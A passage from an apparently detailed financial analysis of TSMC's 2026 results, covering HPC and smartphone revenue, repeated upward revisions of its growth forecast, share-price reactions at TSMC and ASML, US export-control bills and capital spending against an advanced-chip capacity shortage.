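The share can also fall while HPC grows. In the last quarter of 2025, HPC revenue rose 4% in New Taiwan dollars, but its share dropped from 57% to 55% because smartphone revenue rose 11%.

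Multiplying each share by total revenue gives the amounts in US dollars. The shares are rounded to whole percentages, so each amount may be off by up to about US$0.2 billion. The table shows selected quarters.

| | Q1 2025 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPC share | 59% | 57% | 55% | 61% | 66% | 68% |
| HPC revenue (US$ billion) | 15.1 | 18.9 | 18.6 | 21.9 | 26.5 | 31.8 |
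| Smartphone share | 28% | 30% | 32% | 26% | 22% | 21% |
| Smartphone revenue (US$ billion) | 7.1 | 9.9 | 10.8 | 9.3 | 8.8 | 9.8 |

HPC revenue grew about 45%, from US$15.1 billion in the first quarter of 2025 to US$21.9 billion a year later. Its share of total revenue rose by only 2 points because TSMC's other revenue also grew, by about a third. The share alone therefore doesn't show how fast HPC revenue grew. Because of rounding, the 45% could be off by 2 or 3 points, but even the lowest possible value is above the 40.6% growth in TSMC's total revenue.

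HPC accounted for US$6.8 billion of the US$10.4 billion increase in revenue, or about two-thirds, and smartphones for US$2.2 billion.

Dollar amounts are better evidence of demand because a fall in phone sales doesn't change them. But they measure what customers paid, not how many chips they bought, so part of the 45% may reflect higher prices and more packaging.

### Memory prices and phone sales

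The 11% fall in smartphone revenue was mostly seasonal. The drop between the same two quarters a year earlier was about 23%, judging by the published shares. Smartphone revenue was about 31% higher in US dollars than in the first quarter of 2025.

The phone market was nevertheless getting weaker, partly because of AI. AI servers need large amounts of memory, which comes from the same manufacturers that supply phone and PC makers. When AI buyers reserve more of it, the rest becomes more expensive, and phone and PC makers have to raise their prices, accept lower profits or put less memory in each device. Cheap devices are affected most, because memory is a larger part of their cost and their buyers are more sensitive to price.

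Wei warned in January about rising component prices. In April he told Sunny Lin of UBS that expensive memory was affecting price-sensitive products, especially PCs and phones, and that the market was a little softer. He also said that high-end phones were doing better, which helps TSMC because they use its newest nodes. In July and October, he said that higher component prices were still hurting consumer markets.

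TSMC's smartphone revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about US$9.8 billion, almost the same as a year earlier, after growing 31% in the first quarter. This is consistent with weaker phone demand, although a shortage of manufacturing capacity could also have held sales back.

AI demand raises HPC's share by increasing sales of AI chips and by making memory scarce, which holds down sales of phone chips. The scarcity also reduces sales of PC processors, which partly offsets the increase because those processors are part of HPC.

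### HPC after the first quarter

HPC's share rose to 66% in the second quarter and 68% in the third, when smartphones made up 21% of revenue, according to 郑's article *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (2026) on the Chinese business news site Yicai. Seasonal phone orders can't explain this increase, because HPC's third-quarter share was 11 percentage points higher than a year earlier, and it rose from the second quarter even though smartphone revenue grew by 10%.

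In US dollars, HPC revenue was about 68% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, coincidentally the same figure as its share of revenue. HPC accounted for about 95% of TSMC's revenue growth over that year, up from two-thirds in the first quarter.

In the third quarter, HPC as a whole grew faster than the high-fifties percentage rate that TSMC had forecast for accelerators alone. If accelerators made up three-tenths of HPC in the third quarter of 2025, as they did over the full year, and then grew by 57%, the rest of HPC would have had to grow by roughly 70% or more. That is unlikely, even if CPUs and network chips for AI data centres sold very well, because the rest also includes processors for a weak PC market. Accelerator revenue therefore probably grew faster in 2026 than the average rate in TSMC's forecast, which agrees with what Wei said in July.

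## The raised revenue outlook and what followed

On 16 April TSMC raised its forecast for 2026 revenue growth in US dollars from "close to 30%" to "above 30%". The change was small, and TSMC could have reached the new figure even if growth had slowed sharply in the second half of the year. Growth sped up instead, and by October TSMC expected about 44%, or roughly US$17 billion more revenue than 30% growth would have produced.

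### What TSMC forecast in April

TSMC forecast second-quarter revenue of US$39.0 billion to US$40.2 billion and also issued a forecast for the full year. The second-quarter range comes from TSMC's own release, though some press reports put the top at US$42 billion. Only the release's figure fits the 10% growth from the first quarter that Huang gave for the midpoint, since a top of US$42 billion would have implied about 13%.

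In January Wei expected revenue to grow "by close to 30%" in 2026, according to TSMC's transcript. In April he expressed "strong confidence" in growth "above 30%" and gave no upper limit.

"Close to 30%" is an estimate of revenue growth that a result of 44% would prove wrong, whereas "above 30%" is a floor, consistent with any result over 30%. Neither is a promise. Su warns at the start of every call that actual results may differ materially from what management expects, and a forecast doesn't commit any customer to buying that many chips.

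The first quarter alone could account for the April increase. Revenue of US$35.9 billion was US$0.7 billion above the midpoint of January's guidance, which adds about 0.6 percentage points to annual growth. If TSMC had privately expected 29.5% growth in January, that extra revenue would have raised its forecast to 30.1% even if it expected no more from the other three quarters. The new wording was therefore weak evidence that TSMC had become more optimistic about the rest of 2026.

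### What growth of 30% required

TSMC's revenue in 2025 was US$122.4 billion, with US$25.5 billion in the first quarter, US$30.1 billion in the second, US$33.1 billion in the third and US$33.7 billion in the fourth. Growth of 30% would bring 2026 revenue to about US$159.2 billion.

By April, TSMC had already earned or forecast nearly half the revenue it needed to reach the floor. First-quarter revenue plus the midpoint of the second-quarter guidance came to US$75.5 billion, 36% more than in the first half of 2025. TSMC needed another US$83.7 billion in the second half, only 25% more than a year earlier. That required growth of less than 4% a quarter, compared with 6% in the first quarter and a forecast 10% in the second. Even with no growth after the second quarter, full-year revenue would have risen 26%.

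TSMC usually sells more in the second half of the year, partly because of the autumn phone launches. Its published growth rates imply that second-half revenue exceeded first-half revenue by about 27% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. To reach the April floor of 30% annual growth, it needed a rise of only 11% in 2026. Revenue would have grown about 36% over the year if the second half had followed the 2025 pattern, and about 40% if it had followed the 2024 pattern. Two years of rapid AI growth are limited evidence for a forecast, but anyone could have made this calculation on 16 April.

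On the April call, Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan said demand was clearly better than Wei had predicted in January. Sunny Lin of UBS asked how far revenue could rise above the new forecast, given that TSMC was short of capacity. According to LSEG's transcript, Wei said he would have "a more precise number to share with everybody" in July and did not defend 30% as his best estimate.

As Lin's mention of capacity indicates, production limited TSMC's revenue in 2026. Customers wanted more of its advanced chips than it could make, so revenue depended mainly on how many wafers its factories produced and how much it earned from each. Wei said on the same call that a new factory takes two to three years to build, so nearly all of the second half's output had to come from factories that TSMC had already built or was about to finish.

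### The revisions of July and October

Second-quarter revenue was US$40.20 billion, the top of the range TSMC had forecast and 33.7% more than a year earlier. In July, Wei raised the forecast for the year's revenue growth to "slightly above 40%". TSMC expected third-quarter revenue of US$44.6 billion to US$45.8 billion.

Actual third-quarter revenue was US$46.72 billion, up 41.2% from a year earlier and 16% from the second quarter. Revenue for the first nine months reached US$122.8 billion, slightly more than in all of 2025. On 15 October TSMC raised its growth forecast again, to 44%, and left its capital budget unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). This was the third increase of the year, by the count in 黃's *台積電法說》全年營收成長上修至44%！AI需求、2奈米擴產與毛利率展望 8要點一次看* (2026).

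The table converts each forecast into US dollars and shows what it implied for the second half. The April row uses the midpoint of the second-quarter guidance, and the July row uses the actual result.

| Forecast made in | Growth in 2026 | Revenue in 2026 (US$ billion) | Second-half revenue (US$ billion) | Second-half growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | close to 30% | about 159 | – | – |
| April | above 30% | above 159.2 | above 83.7 | above 25% |
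| July | slightly above 40% | slightly above 171.4 | slightly above 95.3 | slightly above 43% |
| October | about 44% | about 176 | about 100 | about 50% |

The July revision was the most informative of the three. Second-quarter revenue had beaten the midpoint of its guidance by only US$0.6 billion, yet TSMC raised its forecast for the year by about US$12 billion, so almost all of the increase was for the second half. Growth could have slowed in those six months and still met the minimum TSMC forecast in April, but it would have to speed up to meet the July forecast.

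October's increase was smaller, at just under US$5 billion. About US$1.5 billion of it was third-quarter revenue above the midpoint of the July guidance. The rest came from the fourth quarter, for which TSMC now expected US$52.3 billion to US$54.3 billion, up from the roughly US$50 billion implied by the July forecast. By October, the forecast for the year was the first nine months' revenue plus the fourth-quarter guidance, which corresponds to full-year growth of 43.0% to 44.7%.

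Analysts had expected TSMC to exceed its July forecast, but by less than its fourth-quarter guidance implied. Before TSMC published that guidance, the market's estimate for fourth-quarter revenue was US$50.35 billion, according to 张. Added to revenue from the first nine months, that would have meant growth of 41% in 2026. The midpoint of TSMC's guidance was 6% above the estimate.

### TSMC's forecasting record

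The April figure could have been low because TSMC was unsure about the second half, or because it habitually forecasts less than it expects to achieve. Its quarterly guidance gives some evidence of this habit. The table compares the guidance for five quarters with the results, in billions of US dollars.

| Quarter | Guidance | Result | Result compared with midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 31.8–33.0 | 33.10 | +2.2% |
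| Q4 2025 | 32.2–33.4 | 33.73 | +2.8% |
| Q1 2026 | 34.6–35.8 | 35.90 | +2.0% |
| Q2 2026 | 39.0–40.2 | 40.20 | +1.5% |
| Q3 2026 | 44.6–45.8 | 46.72 | +3.4% |

Revenue was above the forecast range in four of these five quarters and at the top of it in the other, so the top of the range was a better forecast than the midpoint every time. If TSMC had centered its ranges on its best estimate, some results should have fallen in the lower half.

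Exchange rates can hide this pattern. Reuters' *TSMC posts forecast-beating Q3 revenue surge on AI boom* (2025) did its own conversion of TSMC's third-quarter 2025 revenue from New Taiwan dollars to US$32.47 billion, which it described as in the middle of the guided range. A week later TSMC (2025) reported US$33.10 billion, slightly above the range.

TSMC's forecast for 2025 was also a little low, even late in the year. In October 2025 Wei expected revenue to grow "close to mid-30s percent", according to a call transcript published by Stock Alarm (2025), and it grew 35.9%. He already knew the results of three quarters, so most of the error came from the fourth, for which TSMC (2025) had forecast too little revenue.

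These quarterly errors average 2.4%, which is much too small to explain what happened in 2026. A result 2.4% above the April floor would have meant growth of 33% for the year, not 44%. The five quarters also all fall within one boom, with no downturn, so they are not independent tests. A company that sets its guidance honestly can be too low several times in a row if demand keeps rising faster than it expects.

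Wei's call for prudence in April shows little about how worried he was that month, because it seems to be a standard part of his presentation. In January he named tariffs and rising component prices as risks and said TSMC would be "prudent in our business planning". In April he used nearly the same sentence, with the war in the Middle East in place of tariffs. He repeated the sentence in July, according to LSEG's transcript, shortly before raising the forecast by about 10 percentage points.

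The start of N2 production is further evidence that the April outlook was understated. Growth in N2 sales added at most about US$2.5 billion to third-quarter revenue. To reach the April floor, quarterly revenue in the second half had to average only US$2.2 billion more than the midpoint of the second-quarter guidance. N2 alone could have supplied most of that increase if it did not replace sales of older nodes. Sales of older nodes also grew.

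In January, TSMC already expected a large increase in N2 output. Huang forecast that month that N2 would dilute the 2026 gross margin by 2 to 3 points, and a node can have that much effect only if TSMC makes a lot of it. Such a large increase seems hard to reconcile with growth of barely 30%, unless TSMC also expected its older nodes to stagnate or shrink.

There were also good reasons for doubt. In April Taiwan's government had said it had enough liquefied natural gas to last until at least May, which left supply for the second half of the year uncertain. Wei's concern about consumer products was also justified, as smartphone revenue in the third quarter was no higher than a year earlier. The forecast turned out to be too low because high-performance computing grew so fast that weak phone sales had little effect on total revenue.

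TSMC (2026) reported that revenue in April, the first month announced after the forecast, fell 1.1% from March and was only 17.5% higher than a year earlier, in New Taiwan dollars. The year-on-year figure was less of a reason for caution than it seemed, because April 2025 had been unusually strong. TSMC's *2026 Monthly Revenue* (2026) lists year-on-year growth of 30.1% in May and 67.9% in June, although revenue itself rose only from NT$411 billion in April to NT$443 billion in June. Most of the change in the growth rate came from the 2025 figures, which fell from about NT$350 billion in April to NT$264 billion in June.

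Management probably became more optimistic about demand between April and July, since it also raised the year's capital budget. The factories for the second half were largely in place, but TSMC could not know months ahead exactly how many more wafers it would get from them by improving productivity.

By a rough seasonal calculation, ordinary second-half growth would have brought the year to between 36% and 40%, so 6 to 10 of the 14 percentage points between 30% and 44% were foreseeable from public figures in April. TSMC could presumably foresee at least as much, because it knew its customers' orders and its own production plans. At most, the other 4 to 8 points came from events nobody outside the company could have predicted. Understatement therefore seems to be the larger part of the explanation, and Wei came close to saying so when he put off the precise number until July.

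### October sales and the fourth quarter

TSMC expects fourth-quarter revenue of US$53.3 billion at the midpoint of its guidance, 14% more than in the third quarter and 58% more than a year earlier. If revenue exceeds the midpoint by a margin within the range of the previous five quarters, it will be between US$54.1 billion and US$55.1 billion, and full-year revenue will grow by about 45%.

October is the only month of the quarter with published sales so far. Revenue was NT$586.89 billion, up 14.7% from September and 59.7% from October 2025, and 14% above the previous monthly record, set in August. For the first ten months, revenue was up 43.3% in New Taiwan dollars. 黃 (2026) attributes the October figure to orders for new iPhones as well as AI chips in *台積電10月營收衝上5,868億元！再創單月歷史新高、年增近6成*. He calculates that November and December would have to average about NT$570 billion, slightly less than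 October's revenue, for TSMC to reach the top of its range.

This calculation uses TSMC's assumed exchange rate of NT$31.8 to the US dollar. EconoTimes' *TSMC's October Sales Hit Record NT$586.89 Billion, Up 59.7% From 2025* (2026) converts October's revenue to US$17.81 billion, a rate of about NT$33. Three months like October would bring in US$55.4 billion at TSMC's rate, well above its range, but US$53.4 billion at EconoTimes' rate, almost exactly the midpoint. The weaker New Taiwan dollar also inflates October's 59.7% growth. Taiwan News put October 2025 revenue at US$11.86 billion, so revenue grew about 50% in US dollars.

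A single month is a poor guide to a quarter. TSMC made 35% of its revenue for the first quarter of 2026 in the first month, but only 31% in the first month of the third quarter. At TSMC's exchange rate, those shares and October's sales imply fourth-quarter revenue of between US$52 billion, just below the guidance, and US$59 billion. A year earlier, Taiwan News reported that October's sales and TSMC's guidance implied NT$309 billion to NT$327 billion a month for November and December 2025, but the two months averaged NT$339 billion.

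## Why TSMC and ASML shares fell after strong results

TSMC's shares fell about 3% in New York on 16 April 2026, the day it reported its first-quarter profit, and 2.6% in Taipei the next day. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines that print advanced chips, had fallen 4.2% on 15 April after raising its sales forecast. Share prices already reflect the results investors expect, so they can fall on good news if investors had hoped for better. It is fairly clear that ASML's shares fell because its second-quarter forecast was below analysts' estimates. The cause of TSMC's fall is less certain, but the evidence best fits investors selling after a steep rise in the price. The shares reached a new high a week later.

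### The falls in New York and Taipei

TSMC's conference began at 2 p.m. Taipei time on 16 April, after the local stock exchange had closed, so investors in New York were the first to trade on the results. MarketBeat (2026) reported that the depositary receipts traded at US$363.26 during that session, 3.2% below the previous close of US$375.10. Trading volume was already 88% above the daily average.

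TSMC's shares then fell in Taipei on Friday, 17 April. *TSMC Drops 55 NTD, Taiwan Stocks Fall 327 Points* (Chiang, 2026) reported that they closed at NT$2,030, down NT$55. *Taiex's gains eroded as TSMC falls to negative territory* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) gives the fall as 2.64%. The table shows closing prices in Taipei around the results.

| Date | Closing price (NT$) | Change on the day |
|---|---|---|
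| 14 April | 2,055 | +3.3% |
| 15 April | 2,080 | +1.2% |
| 16 April (before the conference) | 2,085 | +0.2% |
| 17 April | 2,030 | −2.6% |
| 20 April | 2,025 | −0.2% |
| 24 April | 2,185 | +5.0% |

The falls in New York and Taipei were probably one reaction, because investors in Taipei could not respond until Friday, after they had seen the New York price.

In the three trading days before the conference, the shares had risen 4.8%, from NT$1,990 to a record NT$2,085. Friday's fall erased a little more than half of that gain. It reduced TSMC's market value by about NT$1.4 trillion, or US$45 billion, but the percentage change was ordinary for this stock. The shares rose by more than 2.6% on both 14 April and 24 April, when TSMC published no quarterly results.

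### What investors already knew

Investors use their own profit forecasts to decide what a company's shares are worth, then compare the actual profit with those forecasts. If they all expect profit to rise 58% and it does, they have no new reason to buy or sell.

Investors knew TSMC's revenue before the results came out, because the company publishes its sales every month. On 10 April, TSMC (2026) reported revenue of NT$415.19 billion for March, up 45.2% from a year earlier, and NT$1,134.10 billion for the quarter. The results on 16 April repeated the quarterly figure.

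TSMC had already published its revenue for the quarter, but not its profit. Analysts' forecasts compiled by the data company LSEG averaged NT$543.3 billion, and the actual profit was NT$572.48 billion, 5.4% higher. Since revenue was already known, the surprise came from the net profit margin, which was 50.5% rather than the 47.9% implied by the forecasts.

The surprise itself, an extra NT$29 billion, was worth only about NT$1.13 a share, or 0.05% of the share price. Nearly all of a share's value depends on profits in later years, so an unexpectedly good quarter matters mainly if it changes investors' forecasts for those years. TSMC's margin rose partly because of a favourable exchange rate, which gave them only limited reason to revise those forecasts.

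The consensus can also be lower than what investors expect. TSMC regularly beat its own guidance, so many investors probably counted on a good result. Nobody publishes these expectations, so it is hard to tell whether a result 5% above consensus exceeded them or fell short.

Besides the margins, the new information on 16 April was TSMC's second-quarter guidance, slightly higher outlook for the year, spending plans and comments on the war. Huang also said the tax rate would rise from just under 17% in the first quarter to around 20% in the second, because TSMC had to book a tax on undistributed earnings. The full-year forecast stayed at 17% to 18%, so the increase affected only the timing of the tax expense.

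### Four explanations for TSMC's fall

Dealers in Taipei blamed profit-taking, meaning that investors sold to secure their gains. Focus Taiwan wrote that investors "sold on news", and Kevin Su, an analyst at Hua Nan Securities, said the stock had soared in recent sessions. Investors who buy in the hope of good results have a reason to sell once the results are out. On 14 April, before the results, foreign institutions bought a net NT$68.91 billion of Taiwanese shares, and the analyst Adam Lin told Focus Taiwan that TSMC was their top choice.

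Profit-taking is a weak explanation because it fits almost any fall. TSMC had closed at its highest price ever on 16 April, so nearly everyone who owned the shares could sell at a profit on 17 April, whatever their reason for selling. Profit-taking also doesn't explain why buyers would not pay the previous day's price. The quick recovery is better evidence of profit-taking, since shares that fall because investors have lowered their profit forecasts usually need new information to recover.

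A modest outlook could also have disappointed investors. At the midpoint of TSMC's guidance, second-quarter operating profit would be about 9% higher than in the first quarter. With the higher tax rate, net profit would grow by only about 5%, compared with 13% in the first quarter. The forecast for the year had risen only slightly. If this was the cause, analysts should have cut their profit forecasts after the call, or at least raised them by less than investors had hoped. But the JPMorgan analyst said on the call that demand had improved, which doesn't sound like a reason to cut forecasts.

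With its July results, TSMC raised its growth forecast by about 10 percentage points, but its shares fell again, by 4% (Constantin, 2026, *TSMC posted record $40 billion revenue. Its stock fell 4%*). Chip shares in general were doing badly that month, so this is only a rough test of whether a much better outlook can prevent a fall.

The increase in planned capital spending seems too small to explain April's fall directly. TSMC said it would spend near the top of its existing range of US$52 billion to US$56 billion. That is at most US$2 billion more than the middle of the range, a small fraction of the US$45 billion that TSMC lost in market value. The news could still have mattered if investors took it as a sign that TSMC would build too many factories.

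In that case, shares in TSMC's suppliers should have done better than TSMC's, because the suppliers would receive the money first. Two Taiwanese suppliers rose on 20 April, Marketech International by 10% and Scientech by 6.3%, but ASML, which is far larger, did not benefit. The average price ASML paid for its own shares in its buyback programme fell from €1,233 on 16 April to €1,227 the next day (ASML, 2026).

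The war is the least convincing of the four explanations. A threat to Taiwan's energy supply would hurt most of the companies on its stock exchange, but on 17 April shares other than TSMC's rose on average. Focus Taiwan reported that a fall of NT$30 in TSMC's shares took about 240 points off the Taiex, Taiwan's main share index. The fall of NT$55 on 17 April would therefore have taken off about 440 points, but the index lost only 328, so the other shares must have added more than 100. The index of smaller companies traded over the counter closed at a record that day.

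Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz again over the following weekend. If investors were worried about TSMC's supplies, this should have hurt its shares, but they slipped only 0.25% on Monday and the Taiex rose. However, war news had probably contributed to the rise before the results. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan shares extend strength to end above 37,000 points* (2026) attributed the market's gains on 16 April to hopes for new talks between the United States and Iran.

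A one-day price move rarely shows which explanation is right, because it combines investors' reactions to everything the company announced. When shares trade during an earnings call, analysts can check which remark came just before a fall, but neither of TSMC's two markets was open during the April call. The timing of the rise and the speed of the recovery make profit-taking the more likely explanation, though some sellers may well have found the outlook a little dull.

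### ASML's second-quarter forecast

ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use very short-wavelength light to print the finest patterns on a wafer. The machines can cost US$300 million each, and TSMC is one of the main buyers. Investors therefore treat ASML's orders as another sign of how much chipmakers plan to build.

On 15 April ASML (2026) reported first-quarter sales of €8.77 billion and raised its 2026 sales forecast from €34–39 billion to €36–40 billion. It forecast second-quarter sales of €8.4–9.0 billion. The table compares these figures, using the midpoint of each forecast, with analysts' expectations. The full-year expectation comes from RTÉ's *ASML lifts 2026 forecast as surging AI demand boosts new orders* (2026) and the others from Newsquawk's *Daily European Equity Opening News* (2026).

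| € billion | ASML | Analysts expected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-quarter sales | 8.77 | 8.55 | +2.6% |
| First-quarter net profit | 2.76 | 2.58 | +7.0% |
| Second-quarter sales forecast | 8.7 | 9.08 | −4.2% |
| 2026 sales forecast | 38.0 | 37.7 | +0.8% |

The second-quarter forecast was the only part of ASML's results that was worse than expected, and even the top of its range was below the analysts' estimate. *European Stocks Fall Led by ASM, Luxury Stocks* (Gabriel, 2026) and the market commentary *Stock Market Update* (2026) both attribute the fall to this forecast. The timing supports this explanation, because ASML published its results at 7 a.m. and its shares were already down about 3% before European trading began, hours before management's call with investors.

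The fall was also specific to ASML. Reuters' *European equities dip as investors track Mideast updates, corporate earnings* (2026) reported that ASML lost 4.2% while Europe's technology sector fell 0.3%. ASML made up about a third of the sector index, so the other technology shares must have risen by around 1.6% on average. Aixtron, a German maker of chip equipment that had also raised its forecast, gained 20%. The war or a general fear about chips is therefore an unlikely explanation for ASML's fall.

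Investors were disappointed mostly by the timing of ASML's sales. Its first-quarter sales plus its second-quarter forecast came to €17.5 billion, less than 1% below what analysts had expected for the two quarters. Its full-year forecast implied about €20.5 billion in the second half, nearly €0.5 billion more than analysts had estimated. But sales in the second half are less certain than sales in the current quarter, and investors had already priced in a lot of growth. ASML's shares had risen 40% since the start of the year, and some analysts considered them expensive.

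### China and the MATCH Act

China's share of ASML's system sales, which exclude servicing and upgrades, fell from 36% in the last quarter of 2025 to 19% in the first quarter of 2026. System sales to China fell from about €2.7 billion to €1.2 billion, while those to the rest of the world rose slightly, from €4.9 billion to €5.1 billion. South Korea's share doubled to 45% as memory chip makers expanded.

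Caixin's *ASML's China Sales Slump as Export Curbs Bite* (2026) attributes the decline to US export controls. Those controls limit what ASML can sell in China, but they are a doubtful explanation for such a large change in a single quarter. ASML expected China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026, so 19% was close to its plan, and the earlier 36% looks more like the exception.

A new US bill, the MATCH Act, threatened part of ASML's remaining sales in China. ASML has never been allowed to sell EUV machines there. According to Quartz (2026), the bill would extend the restrictions to its less advanced immersion machines, which use deep ultraviolet light and print through a thin layer of water. Trading Economics' *European Stocks Move Higher* (2026) reported that ASML's shares fell around 3% on 7 April, when lawmakers unveiled the bill. Investors had known about the bill for a week when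 the results came out, so it explains that fall better than the one on 15 April.

ASML said its 2026 forecast allowed for possible new export controls. Roger Dassen, its chief financial officer, said the controls could push sales toward the lower end of the range. At the bottom of the range, €36 billion, sales would be €2 billion below the midpoint, a shortfall equal to about a quarter of ASML's expected sales in China. Dassen thought other customers might buy the machines that Chinese companies could no longer get, which is plausible when chipmakers everywhere are short of capacity.

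The bill may even have raised ASML's sales in the short run. ASML had expected sales of immersion machines to decline in 2026 but now expected them to stay almost flat. Janardan Menon, an analyst at Jefferies, suggested that Chinese customers might be buying early, before a ban. If so, some of the sales added to the 2026 forecast would otherwise have come in later years, and investors had good reason not to pay more for the shares because of them.

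Congress had still not passed the bill in early December. Lawmakers moved in July to add three export-control measures aimed at China to the annual defence bill, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to attach three export-control bills to it. The main one would stop Nvidia from selling Blackwell-class processors to China for at least 18 months, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported on 8 December that the restrictions on chipmaking machines may be delayed until the new year.

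### The shares after April

TSMC's shares soon recovered from their April fall, and its revenue and profit reached new records in both of the next two quarters. The shares closed at an all-time high of NT$2,185 on 24 April, according to FTV News' *Taiwan shares surge 1,218 points to close at record high 38,932* (2026). On 26 May they closed at NT$2,270, 12% above their close on 17 April.

The shares were more volatile in the summer. *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing (NYSE:TSM) Shares Down 4.5%* (Byerly, 2026) reports that the New York receipts fell 4.5% to about US$408.50 on 10 June. That was still 9% above their price just before the April results. As in April, there were two explanations for the 4% fall after the July results, and both could be right. Constantin attributed it to growing doubts about AI spending. An analyst quoted by Focus Taiwan saw nothing wrong with TSMC's business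 and blamed investors in South Korea and elsewhere who were selling chip shares to reduce their debts.

ASML's shares fell another 4.2% in mid-October, matching the fall its sales forecast caused in April. Trading Economics' *European Stocks Close Mixed* (2026) linked the October fall to a worldwide drop in chip shares after news of slower revenue growth at Anthropic, an AI developer and a customer several steps down ASML's supply chain.

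Demand for ASML's machines also held up after April, so the fall in its shares was not a warning of weak demand. In early December, *ASML-Aktie* (Schröder, 2026) described demand as still strong, although fears about exports were weighing on the shares. The shares gained 4.7% on 3 December (*ASML Holding Aktie*, 2026), but the export risk that investors had reacted to on 7 April was still unresolved.

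## Capital spending and the shortage of advanced chip capacity

TSMC couldn't make enough advanced chips in 2026 and couldn't quickly increase output, because a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output. Most of the US$60 billion to US$64 billion it plans to spend on factories and equipment this year will therefore add to supply only in 2028 and later. Huang expects revenue to keep growing faster than this spending, but spending grew faster in 2025 and will almost certainly do so again in 2026. TSMC may lose customers to Samsung, Intel or Terafab, a chip factory that Elon Musk's companies plan to build in Texas, if it builds too little, but building too much would leave it paying for idle machines.

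### Why more money doesn't bring more chips at once

In April, Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan asked Wei how long the shortage would last. By the figures Wei gave in reply, a factory that TSMC starts in 2026 will open in 2028 or 2029 and reach full output between 2029 and 2031. In January, Wei had said that TSMC's 2026 spending would add almost nothing to output that year and only "a little bit" in 2027, according to the company's transcript. He hoped the gap between supply and demand would narrow in 2028 or 2029.

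The first limit on output is clean-room space. Chipmaking needs large halls with filtered air, because a speck of dust can ruin a circuit. TSMC is so short of this space that it plans to close two old factories, which use 6-inch and 8-inch wafers, and use the space for its most advanced products.

Builders had completed the building for TSMC's second Arizona factory by January 2026, but TSMC does not expect volume production there until the third quarter of 2027 because it must first install and test the equipment.

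Equipment became harder to get during the year. In July Huang said he did not foresee any bottlenecks in TSMC's expansion plans. By October, 张 reports, he was describing equipment supply as tight, though he added that TSMC had prepared with its suppliers well in advance. A bigger budget can only partly solve the problem, because other chipmakers want the same machines and the suppliers also need time to expand.

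Production lines also can't simply switch between nodes, because each node has its own sequence of steps. N5 and N3 are similar enough that TSMC can convert N5 machines to make N3 wafers, but every conversion reduces the N5 capacity that Nvidia's Blackwell processors need.

TSMC can still get a good deal more from its existing factories. Between the first and third quarters of 2026, N3 rose from 25% to 33% of wafer revenue while N5 fell from 36% to 28%. If wafer revenue grew in line with total revenue, N3 sales rose by about 70% in half a year and N5 sales hardly changed. None of the new N3 factories had opened by then. Some of the increase may have come from higher prices and from wafers already in production in the first quarter, but conversions and better productivity must have contributed.

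Demand was also growing. In July, Robert Sanders of Deutsche Bank said analysts assumed demand for N3 and newer nodes was 30% to 50% above what TSMC could supply, and asked whether the true figure was higher. Wei would not give a number but called the shortfall "a very big gap", according to LSEG.

### The budget for 2026

In January, TSMC set its 2026 capital budget at US$52–56 billion. In April it said it would spend near the top of that range, and in July it raised the range to US$60–64 billion. It kept the new range in October.

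Huang declined to forecast spending beyond 2026, but in April he noted that US$56 billion in a single year was already more than half of the US$101 billion TSMC had spent in the previous three years. He expected spending over the next three years to be "significantly higher". Even if annual spending stayed at the middle of the July range, it would total about US$186 billion from 2026 to 2028, 84% more than in the previous three years.

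Wei attributed the July increase to stronger demand and higher machine prices, but did not say how much each contributed. Because of the higher prices, not all of the increase will buy additional capacity. Newer nodes also cost more to equip, so spending grows faster than capacity. TSMC says that the same monthly output requires substantially more investment on N2 than on N3, and that A14 will be more expensive still.

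TSMC plans to put 70% to 80% of the budget, or US$42 billion to US$51 billion, into advanced nodes. About 10% will go to specialty technologies such as image sensors, and the remaining 10% to 20% to packaging, testing and masks.

TSMC's capital spending was US$11.1 billion in the first quarter, US$15.7 billion in the second and US$13.8 billion in the third. The nine-month total of US$40.6 billion was almost as much as in all of 2025. To reach even the bottom of its range, TSMC has to spend US$19.4 billion in the fourth quarter, 24% more than in the second. That is possible, since the amount depends on when machines arrive, but a total near the bottom of the range looks more likely than one near the top.

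### Whether revenue is growing faster than spending

Sunny Lin of UBS asked in April how capital spending would grow compared with revenue. Huang answered that revenue had grown faster in the past few years and that this would continue "if we do our job right". He therefore expected no sudden jump in capital intensity, which is capital spending as a share of revenue.

The table tests both statements. It uses TSMC's October forecast of 44% revenue growth for 2026.

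| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending (US$ billion) | 29.8 | 40.9 | 60–64 |
| Revenue (US$ billion) | 90.1 | 122.4 | about 176 |
| Spending as a share of revenue | 33% | 33% | 34–36% |
| Growth in spending | – | 37% | 47–56% |
| Growth in revenue | – | 36% | 44% |

Spending grew slightly faster than revenue in 2025. It was also on course to do so in 2026 when Huang made his statement, because US$56 billion would have been 37% more than in 2025 and TSMC was forecasting revenue growth of "above 30%". Revenue would grow faster than spending in 2026 only if TSMC spent less than about US$59 billion, which is below its own range. Huang's description fits 2024 better, when spending was about the same as in 2023 while sales rose strongly.

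His second statement has held up. Capital intensity has risen by at most 3 percentage points, because revenue grew much more than TSMC had forecast. If revenue had grown by only 30%, a budget of US$62 billion would have equaled 39% of revenue.

Comparing spending and revenue in the same year is also a little unfair to Huang, since the factories TSMC is paying for now will earn their revenue later. But the long-term forecast TSMC gave in January doesn't support his claim. It implies growth of 25% a year from 2024, which would bring revenue to about US$275 billion in 2029. TSMC is so far ahead of that path that it could reach that figure by growing only 16% a year from 2026. Analysts expect capital spending to rise faster than that in 2027. 张 cites an average forecast of US$75 billion, 21% above the middle of the 2026 range, with Goldman Sachs at US$85 billion and UBS at US$90 billion. If UBS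 is right, revenue would have to grow by more than 45% in 2027 to outpace spending.

TSMC presumably raised the budget because it expects more revenue than its January forecast implies. For now, though, Huang's claim is about what TSMC hopes its new factories will earn.

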